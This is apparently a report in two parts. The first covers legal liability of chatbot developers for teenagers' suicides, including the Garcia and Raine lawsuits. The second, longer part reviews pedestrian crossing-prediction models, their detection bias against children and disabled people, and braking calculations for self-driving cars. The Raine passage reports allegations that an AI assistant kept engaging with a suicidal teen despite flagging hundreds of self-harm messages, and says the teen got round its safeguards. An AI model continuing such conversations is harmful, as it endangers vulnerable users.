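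Legislators also have a reason to keep the trigger for referral narrow. Bad sleep is common, and a duty to refer everyone who mentions it would send crisis numbers to many parents who are sleeping badly because of a newborn. An explicit statement is better evidence, and a rule based on one is easier for operators to follow and regulators to check.

The law already has other kinds of trigger, though. Peart and colleagues note that coercive control becomes a crime in England and Wales when the behaviour is repeated or continuous, so the offence depends on a pattern. British domestic abuse workers use a checklist on which 14 or more "yes" answers normally send a case to a meeting of several agencies. In the United States, the body that accredits healthcare organisations requires mental health services to screen everyone aged 12 or over for suicidal thoughts with a validated questionnaire, so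 a patient's arrival is enough to trigger the duty. Legislators could therefore write a trigger for AI assistants based on signs that accumulate. But the existing triggers rely on trained staff who can ask follow-up questions, and an assistant might apply the same checklist badly.

The laws may also miss people who use products they don't cover. In a UK survey of 2,000 adults that Peart and colleagues cite, 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health, and two thirds of those had used a general-purpose assistant. California defines a companion by what the system can do, which may well include such assistants. New York's narrower definition covers systems designed to simulate a sustained relationship, remember earlier conversations and ask unprompted emotional questions. Britain's Online Safety Act applies to some generative AI services, but its definitions have so far left out general-purpose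 assistants.

### What a developer could have foreseen

Where no statute applies, a family can still sue for negligence or for a defective product. Both claims depend heavily on what the developer could reasonably have foreseen. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, the American judge Learned Hand wrote the test for negligence as a formula. A defendant is careless if the burden of a precaution, B, is less than the probability of the accident, P, times the loss, L:

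B < PL.

This is the caution threshold written with different symbols. California's risk-benefit test for a defective design weighs similar factors, including how likely and how grave the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, and what it would have cost.

The law generally requires a developer to have been able to foresee the kind of harm and the kind of user affected, but not which user would be harmed. This standard is less demanding than clinical prediction, which largely fails for individuals. In October 2025, OpenAI published an estimate of how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning, which makes it hard to argue now that such users are unexpected. The estimate is weaker evidence of what anyone could have foreseen before then.

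In common-law countries, a defendant who is liable for an injury generally has to pay for all of it, even if the victim was unusually frail. A careless driver therefore cannot reduce the damages by showing that a younger person would only have been bruised.

Foreseeing a suicide does not always create a duty to prevent it. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that church counsellors who were not therapists had no duty to refer a suicidal man to a professional. A developer could compare its assistant to such a counsellor. Families can respond with a claim under product law that the company sold a defective product, which does not require the special relationship a therapist has with a patient.

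In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother sued the makers of the Character.AI app over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025, a federal judge let most of the case go ahead, including product claims about defects in the app itself rather than the ideas expressed in it. The company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech, but the judge declined to rule at that stage that it did. In January 2026, Google and Character.AI agreed to settle this case and several others over teenagers' suicides, as Peart and colleagues report. The settlement ended the case before a jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused the death. Later families can cite the 2025 ruling in their own cases, but it is not binding precedent.

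The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, sued OpenAI in August 2025. Their complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* alleges that the company's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, but that the company neither ended the conversations nor alerted his parents. If this is true, OpenAI's systems had detected the danger to him specifically, so it was more than a foreseeable risk to users in general.

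OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its November 2025 answer to the court, it argued that he had had suicidal thoughts for years before using ChatGPT, and that the assistant had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It also argued that he had misused ChatGPT by getting round its safeguards and by using it under the age of 18 without a parent's consent, both of which broke the terms of use. Under California law, misuse defeats a product claim only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. It is hardly extraordinary for a teenager to ignore terms of use, so that part of the defence looks weak. The argument about causation is stronger, because the family has to show that a safer design would probably have made a difference.

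If OpenAI's count is right, it also shows a limit of the new state laws, because an assistant could fulfill a duty to refer users to crisis services a hundred times and someone could still die. The families' claims concern what the assistant does in the rest of the conversation.

Developers may have another defence in Section 230, the American law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. Peart and colleagues report that, by October 2025, no court had ruled on whether the law covers AI-generated text.

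The EU's new Product Liability Directive will give European claimants a clearer route to compensation for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and counts medically recognised psychological harm as damage. Courts deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use and the specific needs of the group it is intended for. A developer that markets an assistant to teenagers will therefore find it hard to argue that the assistant should be judged by how adults use it.

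## How well can a car predict that a pedestrian will cross?

The best models are right about nine times in ten when researchers test them one to two seconds before a pedestrian might step out, on streets like those in their training data. This result is less reassuring than it sounds because most pedestrians in the main tests never cross, some of the evidence the models use comes from a human driver who has already reacted to the pedestrian, and similar models do little better than guessing on footage from other places.

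### The task

Crossing-intention prediction means estimating from sensor data whether a pedestrian is about to enter the road. Usually, a model receives about half a second of video (16 consecutive frames) from a forward-facing camera in the car. It outputs the probability that the pedestrian will start to cross one to two seconds after the last frame. A probability of 50% or more counts as a prediction of "crossing".

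The term "crossing intent prediction" is slightly misleading, because intending to cross is different from crossing. *Pedestrian Crossing Intent Prediction via Psychological Features and Transformer Fusion* (Ashayer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) defines a crossing intention as the pedestrian's internal decision, as distinct from their future presence on the road. A woman waiting at the kerb for a gap in traffic intends to cross but may not do so for another minute. A child chasing a ball may be in the road a second from now without having decided to cross.

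Yu, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Understanding Interaction as You Need*, define a path forecast as a list of the pedestrian's future coordinates, whereas the answer to the crossing task is a single probability. Most of the models below have "intention" in their titles, but their developers trained and tested them on the action, which is more urgent to know when deciding whether to brake. Still, Mirzabagheri, Ahmadi and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Uncertainty*, argue that forecasts of actions and paths often miss the intention behind them. A system that recognised the waiting woman's intention could allow for her stepping out as soon as a gap opened.

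### Three datasets and their labels

Most research uses two collections of dashcam video, JAAD and PIE. JAAD has 346 clips, each 5 to 10 seconds long, from several places in North America and Europe. It doesn't include the car's measured speed, only labels such as "moving slow" or "decelerating". PIE has more than six hours of video from downtown Toronto and includes the car's measured speed. Its makers filmed in clear daylight, so it has no scenes like the night-time bridge in the German case.

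Researchers use JAAD in two forms. The smaller one contains only pedestrians with detailed behaviour labels, whom *Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Intention with Feature Fusion and Spatio-Temporal Attention* (2021) divides into 495 who are crossing and 191 who are about to. The larger form adds some 2,100 people who do not cross. Counts vary a little between papers. These come from Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors*:

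| Dataset | Pedestrians | Number who cross | Share who cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD, behaviour labels only | 648 | 402 | 62% |
| JAAD, everyone | 2,580 | 490 | 19% |
| PIE | 1,842 | 512 | 28% |

An intention label is an observer's guess, because a video can show whether a pedestrian crossed but not whether they intended to. For the third dataset, PSI, annotators made these guesses about pedestrians in videos of real encounters with cars and explained their reasons. The first version has 110 videos and the second has 204.

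A model trained on such labels learns to reproduce the observers' judgments. If the observers see a child look at a car and wrongly assume that the child will wait, the model can learn the same mistake, and the test will count its wrong prediction as correct.

The annotators' written reasons can also reveal the answer the model is supposed to predict. Ashayer and colleagues' model takes some of its inputs, such as gaze and hesitation, from these descriptions. Someone who writes that a pedestrian is looking at the car and stepping forward has probably already decided that the pedestrian means to cross. The model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.90 on the first version of PSI and 0.78 on the second. A car wouldn't have these descriptions, so it might do worse.

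### From video to probability

*Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (Rahman, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) presents a model called ADAPT that uses all the common kinds of input. For each of the 16 frames, ADAPT receives four pictures and 41 numbers. Two of the pictures are close-ups of the pedestrian, one in colour and one showing depth. The other two cover the whole scene, one labelling each pixel by what it belongs to, such as road or vehicle, and one showing depth. The numbers are the car's speed, four coordinates for a box around the pedestrian, and 36 for the pedestrian's pose.

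An image network turns each picture into a grid of numerical features. ADAPT then combines the close-ups with each other and, separately, the scene-wide pictures. A learned gate adjusts how much the close-ups count relative to the wider scene. A second network processes the 41 numbers frame by frame and can pick up patterns over time, such as a car slowing while the pedestrian's box drifts towards the middle of the picture.

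ADAPT now has three streams of information for every frame: the close-up view, the scene and the motion. It updates each stream using only the two most relevant of the three, which is meant to keep out noise. Finally, a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models, compares the 16 frames with one another and condenses them into a single score, z. The last step converts the score into a probability:

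p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

A score of 0 gives 50%, and a score of 2 gives 88%. The whole calculation takes about 17 milliseconds per pedestrian.

Training penalizes ADAPT for each wrong or unsure answer. Crossers are the minority, so an error on one of them carries a larger penalty. This stops the model from scoring well by always answering "no". Each example has a weight of M/(2n), where M is the number of training examples and n is the number in its class. With PIE's overall shares, the weight would be 1.80 for a crosser and 0.69 for anyone else.

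With ideal training, the weights also make the predicted odds of crossing 2.6 times the true odds (1.80/0.69). An output of 50% then corresponds to a true probability of about 28%, which is the share of people in PIE who cross. A car's planning software would have to correct for this before comparing the output with a caution threshold. The 50% cut-off used in the tests is also far too high for a mild precaution such as easing off the accelerator.

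### What newer methods changed

Early models used recurrent networks to process the frames in sequence. *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024) reports that one of these reached 81% accuracy on PIE, and that a later one reached 87% by adding attention, which gives more weight to the most useful inputs. Transformers rely on attention throughout. ADAPT reaches 92% accuracy, with a precision of 84% and a recall of 81%.

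Recent progress on PIE has been slow, though. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (Li, Zhong and Müller, 2025) presents a transformer that gets 90% on PIE and 93% on the full JAAD set, but a table in the paper includes an earlier model that reached 94% on PIE. The transformer's inputs include hand-made labels for where the pedestrian is looking, whether they gesture and what colour the traffic light is. In a car, perception software would have to supply this information, and its mistakes would probably lower the score.

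Extra detail about the pedestrian does not always improve predictions. *GTransPDM* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reached 92% accuracy on the PIE dataset with a tiny transformer that used only the pedestrian's position and the car's motion. Adding body pose reduced accuracy to 90% on the standard split of the data, but raised it by about one point on a different split. Gaps of a point or two between models may therefore reflect which clips were in the test set.

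Vision-language models, which process images and text, draw on general knowledge about streets. In *GLANCE-LT*, Vinkestijn and You (2026) gave one such model a sheet of eight frames with the pedestrian in a red box, plus a sentence about the car's speed. Their prompt listed seven cues to check, including gaze, waiting, traffic lights and other people crossing. They fine-tuned the model on PIE and used the relative probabilities it assigned to "yes" and "no" as its prediction.

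At four seconds before the event, this model had an AUC of 0.78. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen crosser gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-crosser, so guessing gives 0.5. An older transformer that used only the pedestrian's box and the car's speed did better, at 0.83, and combining the two models gave 0.84. Without the cues in its prompt, the vision-language model had an AUC of only 0.60.

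Uncertainty estimates have so far added little accuracy. Ashayer and colleagues measured how unusual each test case was compared with the training data. Excluding the most unusual 20% raised accuracy on the rest by at most 0.4 percentage points, which would be disappointing if a car relied on such a measure to detect unfamiliar pedestrians.

Otherwise similar models can also differ in how reliable their probabilities are. Gesnouin and colleagues compared each model's confidence with how often it was right. On the full JAAD set, two models had AUCs of 0.70 and 0.71, but the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 3 percentage points for one and 22 for the other. A ranking by AUC alone would not show this difference, but a planner that weighs probabilities against harms needs reliable probabilities.

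### Why high accuracy can mislead

A program that always answers "no" is right 72% of the time on PIE, because 72% of the pedestrians there do not cross, and 81% of the time on the full JAAD set. Xie and colleagues came close to testing such a program when they gave their model only the car's motion on JAAD. It reached 82.5% accuracy with a recall of zero, meaning it identified none of the pedestrians who crossed.

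Many of the non-crossers are also easy cases, such as people walking along the pavement. ADAPT's accuracy is 91% on the full JAAD set but only 74% on the smaller one, where most people are crossing or about to and its AUC is 0.70. The smaller set is closer to a driver's task of judging which of the people who might cross will do so now.

F1 has the opposite weakness. If a share b of pedestrians cross, a program that always answers "yes" has a precision of b and a recall of 1, which gives

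F1 = 2b/(1 + b).

In one of Vinkestijn and You's tests on JAAD, half the pedestrians crossed, so predicting that every pedestrian would cross would score 0.67. The best of the ten models scored 0.68.

The choice of test moments also makes the task easier. If the person crosses, the clip ends one to two seconds before they start. If they don't cross, Li and colleagues count back from the last frame in which the person is visible. A car on the street can't detect in advance when one of these moments is coming, so it has to make a prediction many times a second for everyone in view, and each prediction adds a chance of a false alarm.

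The tests also score each clip separately, even when several show the same pedestrian. Rahman and colleagues use overlapping clips that start every three frames, so one pedestrian can appear in up to eleven nearly identical clips. If a model does well on a few long, easy approaches, each of them counts several times in its score.

### One study, counted two ways

*Predicting Pedestrian Crossing Intentions at Unsignalized Intersections Using Machine Learning* (2025) shows that how well a car appears to predict crossing depends heavily on what is counted. Its data come from drones that hovered over four junctions without traffic lights in Aachen, Germany. The researchers converted the overhead view into what a car could have sensed, removing pedestrians hidden behind other vehicles and keeping only those close to the car's path. This left 687 encounters between a pedestrian and a car.

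The predictor is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many simple decision trees. It uses the car's speed, the time until the car would reach the pedestrian, and a running measure of how fast the pedestrian is moving towards the car's path. It makes a new prediction every tenth of a second.

The mean accuracy was 91.8% per observation, meaning one prediction at one instant. The published breakdown of a typical run doesn't match this figure. It lists 450 correct alarms, 54 false alarms, 509 misses and 1,322 correct negatives, which gives 76% accuracy and 47% recall. The 509 may be a copying error, because the same number appears as the count of misses in a separate test at one junction. About 104 misses would give the stated accuracy and a recall of 81%.

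The study then counted by event, treating each encounter as one case. It raised an alarm only after ten positive predictions in a row, or about one second of agreement. On 152 test encounters, the results were as follows:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed | 17 | 28 | 45 |
| Did not cross | 0 | 107 | 107 |

All 17 alarms were correct, so precision was 100%. The system predicted only 17 of the 45 crossings, a recall of 38%, but its accuracy was still 82%.

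The rule of ten in a row explains much of the drop, because a model can be right at most instants and still fail to raise an alarm. If a model recognises a crosser in 90% of observations and its errors are independent, the chance that ten particular observations in a row are all positive is 0.9^10, or 35%. This is only a rough guide, since real errors tend to cluster and a long approach contains several runs of ten.

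The strict rule was chosen for driver-assistance systems, where false alarms can make drivers stop trusting the warnings. A driverless car has less need for such a strict rule, since it can slow slightly on weak evidence without alarming anyone. The perfect precision is also uncertain, because a system whose alarms were right only 84% of the time would still get 17 out of 17 right about one time in 20.

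The most common failures involved people who stopped at the kerb to watch the traffic. Giving the model their waiting time as an input barely helped. These may be the same people whose slow decisions are hard for human drivers to read.

### The car's own speed as a clue

A human drove the car that filmed the PIE dataset. If the driver braked after seeing someone about to cross, the car's falling speed is an excellent sign that the person will cross, but only because the driver had already predicted it. Azarmi and colleagues warn that using the car's speed as an input can bias predictions.

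The car's own motion seems to have a large effect on these predictions. Xie and colleagues' model was 85% accurate on the PIE dataset and identified 65% of the pedestrians who crossed, using only the car's speed and acceleration. When Li and colleagues removed the car's motion from their model, accuracy fell from 90% to 83%, a bigger drop than when they removed the pedestrian's behaviour or the surroundings. In Vinkestijn and You's tests at two seconds, a prompt that mentioned only the car's speed had an F1 of 0.70, compared with 0.63 for a prompt with all seven cues.

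In a self-driving car, this clue could become circular. If the software predicts that nobody will cross, the car keeps its speed, and the steady speed then counts as evidence that nobody will cross. The model may fail precisely when no human has noticed the danger first.

The effect is only partly circular, because pedestrians also respond to cars. In the drone data, people were more likely to step out in front of slower traffic, and a good predictor should use that. But dashcam footage mixes the pedestrian's response to the car with the driver's response to the pedestrian. Azarmi and colleagues suggest replacing speed with the rate at which the distance between car and pedestrian changes. This rate also reflects the pedestrian's movement, but it still partly reflects the driver's braking.

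The drone data also contain almost no crossings that began with the car less than two seconds away, because most people avoid stepping out then. A model trained on these data therefore gets hardly any examples of the crossings that leave the least time to brake.

### Predictions on unfamiliar streets

Gesnouin and colleagues trained eleven models on one dataset and tested them on another. Performance generally fell, and some models did worse than random guesses that predicted crossing as often as pedestrians actually crossed. General-purpose video models did about as well as those designed for pedestrians, which suggests that the specialized designs were partly tuned to the quirks of one dataset.

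The problem persists in newer work. Vinkestijn and You trained on PIE and tested on JAAD. At three and four seconds before the event, three established models had AUCs between 0.44 and 0.56, about what guessing would give. The vision-language model scored 0.57 at three seconds and 0.63 at four. Its general knowledge may help it cope with new streets, but the JAAD test had only 59 clips at four seconds, about 20 of them of pedestrians who crossed. With so few clips, the AUC has a standard error of about 0.08, so much of the model's lead could be chance.

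The drone study found better transfer between junctions in the same city. Trained on two junctions and tested on a third, its model correctly predicted between 76% and 87% of crossing observations. The study describes the junction with the highest accuracy, 96.6%, as the most predictable. But only 6% of the observations there involved a crossing, so always predicting "no crossing" would have been 94% accurate. At the junction with the lowest accuracy, 89.4%, the same prediction would have been 63% accurate, so the model's improvement over that baseline was largest there.

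### How early must a warning come?

Vinkestijn and You argue that one to two seconds' notice is too short. They calculate that a surprised driver needs 2.5 to 3.4 seconds to stop from speeds of 30 to 70 km/h. Only 14 of 40 papers they reviewed tested predictions more than two seconds ahead, and only seven reached four seconds.

Their figure is for a human driver, and an automated car may react faster. If a car travels at speed v, takes r seconds to react and brakes at a rate a, it covers a distance of rv + v²/(2a) before it stops. Dividing by v gives the warning it needs, measured as the time it would take to reach the pedestrian without braking:

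r + v/(2a).

With a reaction time of half a second, the warning times are:

| Speed | Hard braking (7 m/s²) | Gentle braking (2 m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 1.1 s | 2.6 s |
| 50 km/h | 1.5 s | 4.0 s |
| 70 km/h | 1.9 s | 5.4 s |

On these assumptions, the usual one to two seconds of warning is just about enough for an emergency stop on a dry road. Three or four seconds would let the car slow smoothly at town speeds, making a false alarm much less disruptive. The pedestrian's own movement adds some time, because the prediction is about the first step into the road. Covering two metres takes 1.7 seconds at a walking speed of 1.2 metres per second, but only half a second for a child running at 4 metres per second.

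Four seconds before a crossing, movement towards the road is a weak predictor. In PIE, 38% of future crossers were moving towards the road at that point, against 30% of non-crossers. Head direction was a better predictor, with 73% of crossers and 37% of non-crossers turned to the road. About 27% of the pedestrians in this test crossed. A turned head raises the probability of crossing to about 42%, while movement towards the road raises it only to 32%. Both probabilities are well short of certainty, but either could justify easing off the accelerator.

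The best combined model in the study predicted whether a pedestrian would cross with 87% accuracy one second ahead and 81% four seconds ahead. Always answering "no" would have been right 73% of the time. The model's AUC fell only from 0.88 to 0.84 between those two points. Early warnings therefore seem possible on familiar streets, although the four-second results come from 508 test clips, all filmed in one city.

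A car also has to use the time it gets. Vinkestijn and You cite a 2018 collision in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated test car detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but recognised only 1.2 seconds before impact that it was about to hit her. All these models also need about half a second of video before they can make a prediction, which is too long when a child runs out from behind a van parked right beside the car's path.

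## Does prediction work for children, older and disabled people?

Prediction usually works less well for these groups, though the tests include so few children and disabled people that the size of the gap is uncertain. A car may fail to detect a person, or detect them without recognising that they are a child or disabled. It may also recognise this and still mispredict their movement, because its training data contained too few people like them. Crossing tests on JAAD and PIE measure only this last failure, because the models receive boxes that annotators have drawn around pedestrians, whereas a car has to detect pedestrians itself.

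### Missed by the detector

In *Bias Behind the Wheel* (2023), Li, Chen and colleagues tested eight pedestrian detectors, programs that find people in images, on street scenes from four datasets. They labelled 19,524 of the pedestrians as adults and 591 as children. On average, the detectors missed 43.89% of the children and 23.75% of the adults. An earlier audit, *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019), also found clearly worse results for children. Li's team counted older people as adults, so the test cannot show whether detectors miss them more often than younger adults.

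Detectors that were better overall were not fairer. Cascade R-CNN, the best on adults, missed 5% of adults and 27% of children, a gap of 22 percentage points. PRNet, the worst, missed 45% of adults and 61% of children, a gap of 16 points.

The gap was 22 points by day and 25 at night. Both can be wider than the overall gap because 88% of the children but only about 74% of the adults appeared in daylight, when detectors miss fewer people. The night result is shaky because, judging by the percentages, it rests on only 71 children.

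Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children because they look small. A one-metre-tall child at 29 metres looks as tall as a 1.75-metre adult at 50 metres. A car at 50 km/h covers that 21-metre difference in about 1.5 seconds, which is roughly all the warning time it needs for an emergency stop. In *Descriptor* (2026), which presents a set of thermal images, a child of that height would be only 16.5 pixels tall in one camera's picture at the distance a car needs to brake from 100 km/h.

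These miss rates are out of date, because YOLOX, the newest of the eight detectors, was released in 2021. A self-driving car also takes many successive images of each person, and often uses laser ranging, so it has more chances to detect a child it missed in one image.

How much of the gap remains is unclear. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) tested eight detectors, including three versions of the more recent YOLOv12, on 194,909 pedestrians, but compared poses rather than ages. The detectors were more likely to miss people seen from the side, which is how a car usually sees someone crossing in front of it. Hiding the lower body reduced detection more than hiding the head. A parked car hides the lower body first, and hides more of a child than of an adult. *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Combating Child Labour* (2026) cites two recent studies that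 again found children harder to detect, so some gap probably remains.

### Detected but not recognised

People disagree about who is a child even when studying still images. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving*, Fernández Llorca, Frau and colleagues (2023) labelled more than 90,000 people in six datasets. About 1% were children under 14, and fewer than 1% used a wheelchair or a device such as an electric scooter.

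Five annotators labelled the same sample of about 5,400 people. They agreed on age 94.7% of the time, but nearly everyone was an adult, so chance alone would have produced 90.9% agreement. Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was therefore

(0.947 − 0.909)/(1 − 0.909) ≈ 0.42,

where 1 is perfect agreement. In 50 cases, the annotators split between "child" and "adult". If 1% of the sample were children, there were about as many disputed cases as children.

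The two annotators in the 2023 detector tests agreed much more closely, with kappas of 0.83 to 0.93 on a similar measure. However, they labelled only pedestrians who were at least 50 pixels tall and barely hidden, while a car must also classify people who are distant or half-hidden.

How well a detector recognizes disabled people depends heavily on which mobility aid they use. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, trained seven detectors to find pedestrians and identify their mobility aids. They scored each detector from 0 to 100 by average precision, which rewards both finding a person and choosing the right category. The best detector overall scored 72 for people in self-propelled wheelchairs, 44 for pedestrians without an aid and 9 for people with canes. No detector scored above 14 for people with canes, who were often confused with other pedestrians, probably because a cane is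 so thin. A car that makes this mistake still detects the person, but it may predict that they will cross at an ordinary walking pace.

These scores may overstate how well the detectors work. The "users" were graduate students acting the part in a car park with three wheelchairs, two walkers and two canes, filmed from a four-metre pole. A wheelchair user can be harder to see from a car. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) warns that a wheelchair's low profile can cause a detector to miss it or mistake it for a small vehicle or an obstacle. Cameras also cannot reliably tell that a pedestrian is deaf, or that someone walking normally has dementia.

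### Recognised but mispredicted

For a research centre in Florida, Xu and Wang (2025), in *Mitigating Out-of-distribution Challenges*, tested two path predictors, BiTraP and SGNet. The predictors watched each pedestrian for half a second and forecast the position of the box around them for the next 1.5 seconds. The test used JAAD, PIE and TITAN, a dataset from Tokyo. For the version of BiTraP that makes a single forecast, the results for children under 15 were:

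| Dataset | Pedestrians with age labels | Children's mean squared error, compared with adults' |
|---|---|---|
| JAAD | 648 | 23% higher |
| PIE | 1,835 | 217% higher |
| TITAN | 8,588 | 25% higher |

Squaring exaggerates large errors, so a squared error that is 217% higher means a typical miss about 1.8 times as large. SGNet's squared error on PIE was 254% higher for children and 42% higher for people aged 65 or over.

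The striking results for PIE come from very few children. The dataset includes about 17, or 0.9% of its pedestrians, and only some of them are in the test portion. Many of the differences between children and adults on PIE and TITAN were not statistically significant. Distance may also distort these differences, because the same step covers more pixels when a person is near the camera. A few children walking close to the car could raise the average error for children without being any less predictable.

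The evidence for older people is stronger but inconsistent. On the PIE and TITAN datasets, all the predictors did significantly worse for older people than for other adults. On JAAD, they did better for older people, which Xu and Wang attribute mainly to statistical noise. Xu and Wang also suspect that annotators label pedestrians of unclear age as adults, in which case some errors in predicting children are counted as errors in predicting adults.

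Yoo's team avoided the shortage of children in training data by training a predictor only on children. They extracted 1,351 paths from the re-enacted school-zone videos, then tripled the number by rotating and reflecting them, which added new directions of travel but no new behaviour. The predictor's average position error was between 3.53 and 3.61 for every behaviour, in unstated units. There was no comparison with adults or with a predictor trained on everybody, so the results don't show whether children are harder to predict or whether special training helps.

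### A car that allows for age

VLM-VPI, a system that Pu and colleagues presented in April 2026, changes how a car brakes according to a pedestrian's apparent age. When the car is at a junction and within 15 metres of a pedestrian, a vision-language model describes the camera image, including signs of age. A second language model uses this description and the recorded movements of the car and the pedestrian to predict whether the pedestrian will yield to the car and to classify them as a child, an adult or a senior. It also receives six worked examples, one of a person yielding and one of a person not yielding for each age group.

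If the system predicts that the person will yield, the car carries on, whatever the person's age. Otherwise, the car brakes harder as the distance shrinks, in four steps. The system multiplies the distance for each step by 1.4 for children and 1.2 for seniors. Heavy braking, at 0.7 times the acceleration of gravity, starts 9.35 metres from an adult, 11.22 metres from a senior and 13.09 metres from a child. At 30 km/h, the car covers the extra 3.7 metres for a child in just under half a second. The gentlest step for a child begins at 26 metres and ends at almost 20, so a system that first takes age into account at 15 metres never uses that step.

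The main test of these margins used 180 simulated encounters, 60 for each age group. The pedestrian did not yield in 40 of each group's 60 encounters. A conflict meant that the car and pedestrian would have collided within two seconds if neither had changed course or speed.

| Age group | Conflicts with the adult margin | Conflicts with the age-based margin | Non-yielding pedestrians misread as yielding, with either margin |
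|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 10 | 4 | 3 of 40 |
| Seniors | 11 | 5 | 3 of 40 |
| Adults | 2 | 2 | 1 of 40 |

Conflicts fell by 60% for children and 55% for seniors, but the system mispredicted the same number of pedestrians. Age affects only how the car brakes after the system predicts a crossing, so a child gets no extra protection if the system wrongly predicts that the child will yield.

The simulation also leaves out the behaviour that is supposed to justify the margins. All the simulated pedestrians used the simulator's default walking program, with no added impulsiveness for children. The test therefore shows that braking earlier prevents conflicts, which it would probably do for pedestrians of any age. The simulator advances in fixed steps and can pause until the two models produce their output, so it is unclear whether they would be fast enough on a street, where a car at 30 km/h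 covers 15 metres in 1.8 seconds.

On 24 real clips from PIE, the system correctly predicted whether the person would yield for six of eight children, seven of eight seniors and all eight adults. The test covered prediction but not braking. With only eight people in each group, one error changes a group's score by 12.5 percentage points. Pu and colleagues say the system recognizes age accurately but report no error rate, although the margins depend on recognizing age correctly.

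### More data or simulated people

More footage of children and disabled people would help most with detection. A larger braking margin doesn't help if the car has not detected the person, and a detector can learn from ordinary pictures of children walking. But if only 1% of the people filmed are children, annotators have to look at 100,000 people to find 1,000 children. Xu and Wang point out that children are often in class when researchers film. Filming near schools at the start and end of the day would be more efficient.

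Dangerous behaviour is much rarer still. If the roughly 17 children in PIE crossed as often as its other pedestrians, about five crossed. Researchers can't ask children to run in front of cars, so they stage or simulate more examples.

Simulation is more convincing for appearance than for behaviour, because designers know what a wheelchair looks like but much less about when a particular child will run. A predictor trained on simulated children learns whatever the designers assumed. *WheelPose* (2024) describes software that generates images of wheelchair users to improve models that estimate body posture, partly because real users may find motion-capture equipment hard to get into. For detection, an option that takes less work is a model that looks for whatever a text prompt describes. Zhang and colleagues report that one such model can find wheelchair users without further training.

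### Acting on apparent age

The main objection to acting on apparent age is that the car will sometimes be wrong. Treating a tall child as an adult is worse than treating a short adult as a child, because it may leave the child without a safe margin, while the other mistake only wastes a little time. A car can reduce the danger to tall children by using the probability that someone is a child instead of a yes-or-no label.

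Suppose that a child at the kerb runs out on one occasion in 500 and an adult on one in 10,000. (Both figures are invented.) If the car thinks there is a probability q that the person is a child, the probability that they run out is

q/500 + (1 − q)/10,000.

Let q be the probability that the pedestrian is a child. For a mild precaution with a caution threshold of 0.02%, the car should act once q exceeds about 5%. For a more disruptive one with a threshold of 0.1%, it should act once q exceeds about 47%. The car can therefore take the mild precaution even for someone who is probably an adult and save the disruptive one for someone who may well be a child. This works only if its age estimates are calibrated, which will be hard to check because people disagree over the labels.

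Privacy is the other objection. Pedestrians have not agreed to let a car estimate their age or look for signs of disability, and many are too young to agree. The usual reply would be that the car has to film them anyway to avoid hitting them. It could estimate age from height and gait, use the result for a few seconds and store nothing.

Training images also raise a privacy concern, because developers have to keep and label them. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) blurred the faces in their 467 test images for *Benchmarking Deep Learning Models for Wheelchair Configuration Classification*. *Thermal Detection of People with Mobility Restrictions for Barrier Reduction* (2025) describes an indoor dataset that uses depth images partly for privacy. Both measures make people harder to identify, but a neighbour might still recognise someone by their wheelchair. Even if cars never estimate age,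 developers need to label which pedestrians are children to find out whether a detector misses children more often than adults.

### Treating everyone as a child

A car that gave every pedestrian the same safety margin as a child would not need to estimate anyone's age. It would also protect people with invisible disabilities and children it might otherwise mistake for adults.

In VLM-VPI, this would probably cause little delay, because the margin applies only to people the car already expects to cross. The car has to brake for them anyway and would start at most half a second earlier. Pu and colleagues tried the child's multiplier on seniors, which reduced the seniors' conflicts from five to four, but they didn't try it on adults or measure the delay it would cause.

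The delay would be much longer if the car also slowed for everybody standing near the kerb. Only about 1 in 100 people in the driving datasets are young children, so most of the delay would come from slowing for people who were unlikely to run out. Apparent age is more useful for deciding whether to slow for somebody near the kerb than for deciding whether to brake once somebody is about to cross. It is less useful outside a school at drop-off time, when many pedestrians are children.

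## How can a car plan safely when its prediction may be wrong?

A car can choose a speed that gives it time to react if its prediction is wrong. The clearest case is a pedestrian hidden behind a parked van, because the car can't see anyone whose movements it could predict.

Suppose somebody could step into the car's path d metres ahead. At speed v, with a reaction time of t seconds and braking at a rate a, the car can only just stop in time if its stopping distance equals d:

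vt + v²/(2a) = d.

Solving for v gives the highest speed from which it can stop:

v = √(a²t² + 2ad) − at.

With hard braking at 7 m/s², the results are:

| Visible distance | Half-second reaction | 1.5-second reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 11 mph | 5 mph |
| 8 m | 17 mph | 10 mph |
| 16 m | 27 mph | 17 mph |

These figures are illustrative and are not a reconstruction of any crash. They apply to a dry road and a person who is already in the car's path when first appearing.

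A small increase in a car's starting speed can greatly increase its speed at impact. With 8 metres of visible road and a half-second reaction time, a car that starts at 20 mph is still doing about 12 mph when it reaches the person. One that starts at 25 mph is doing about 21 mph, because it covers 5.6 of the 8 metres before it starts to brake.

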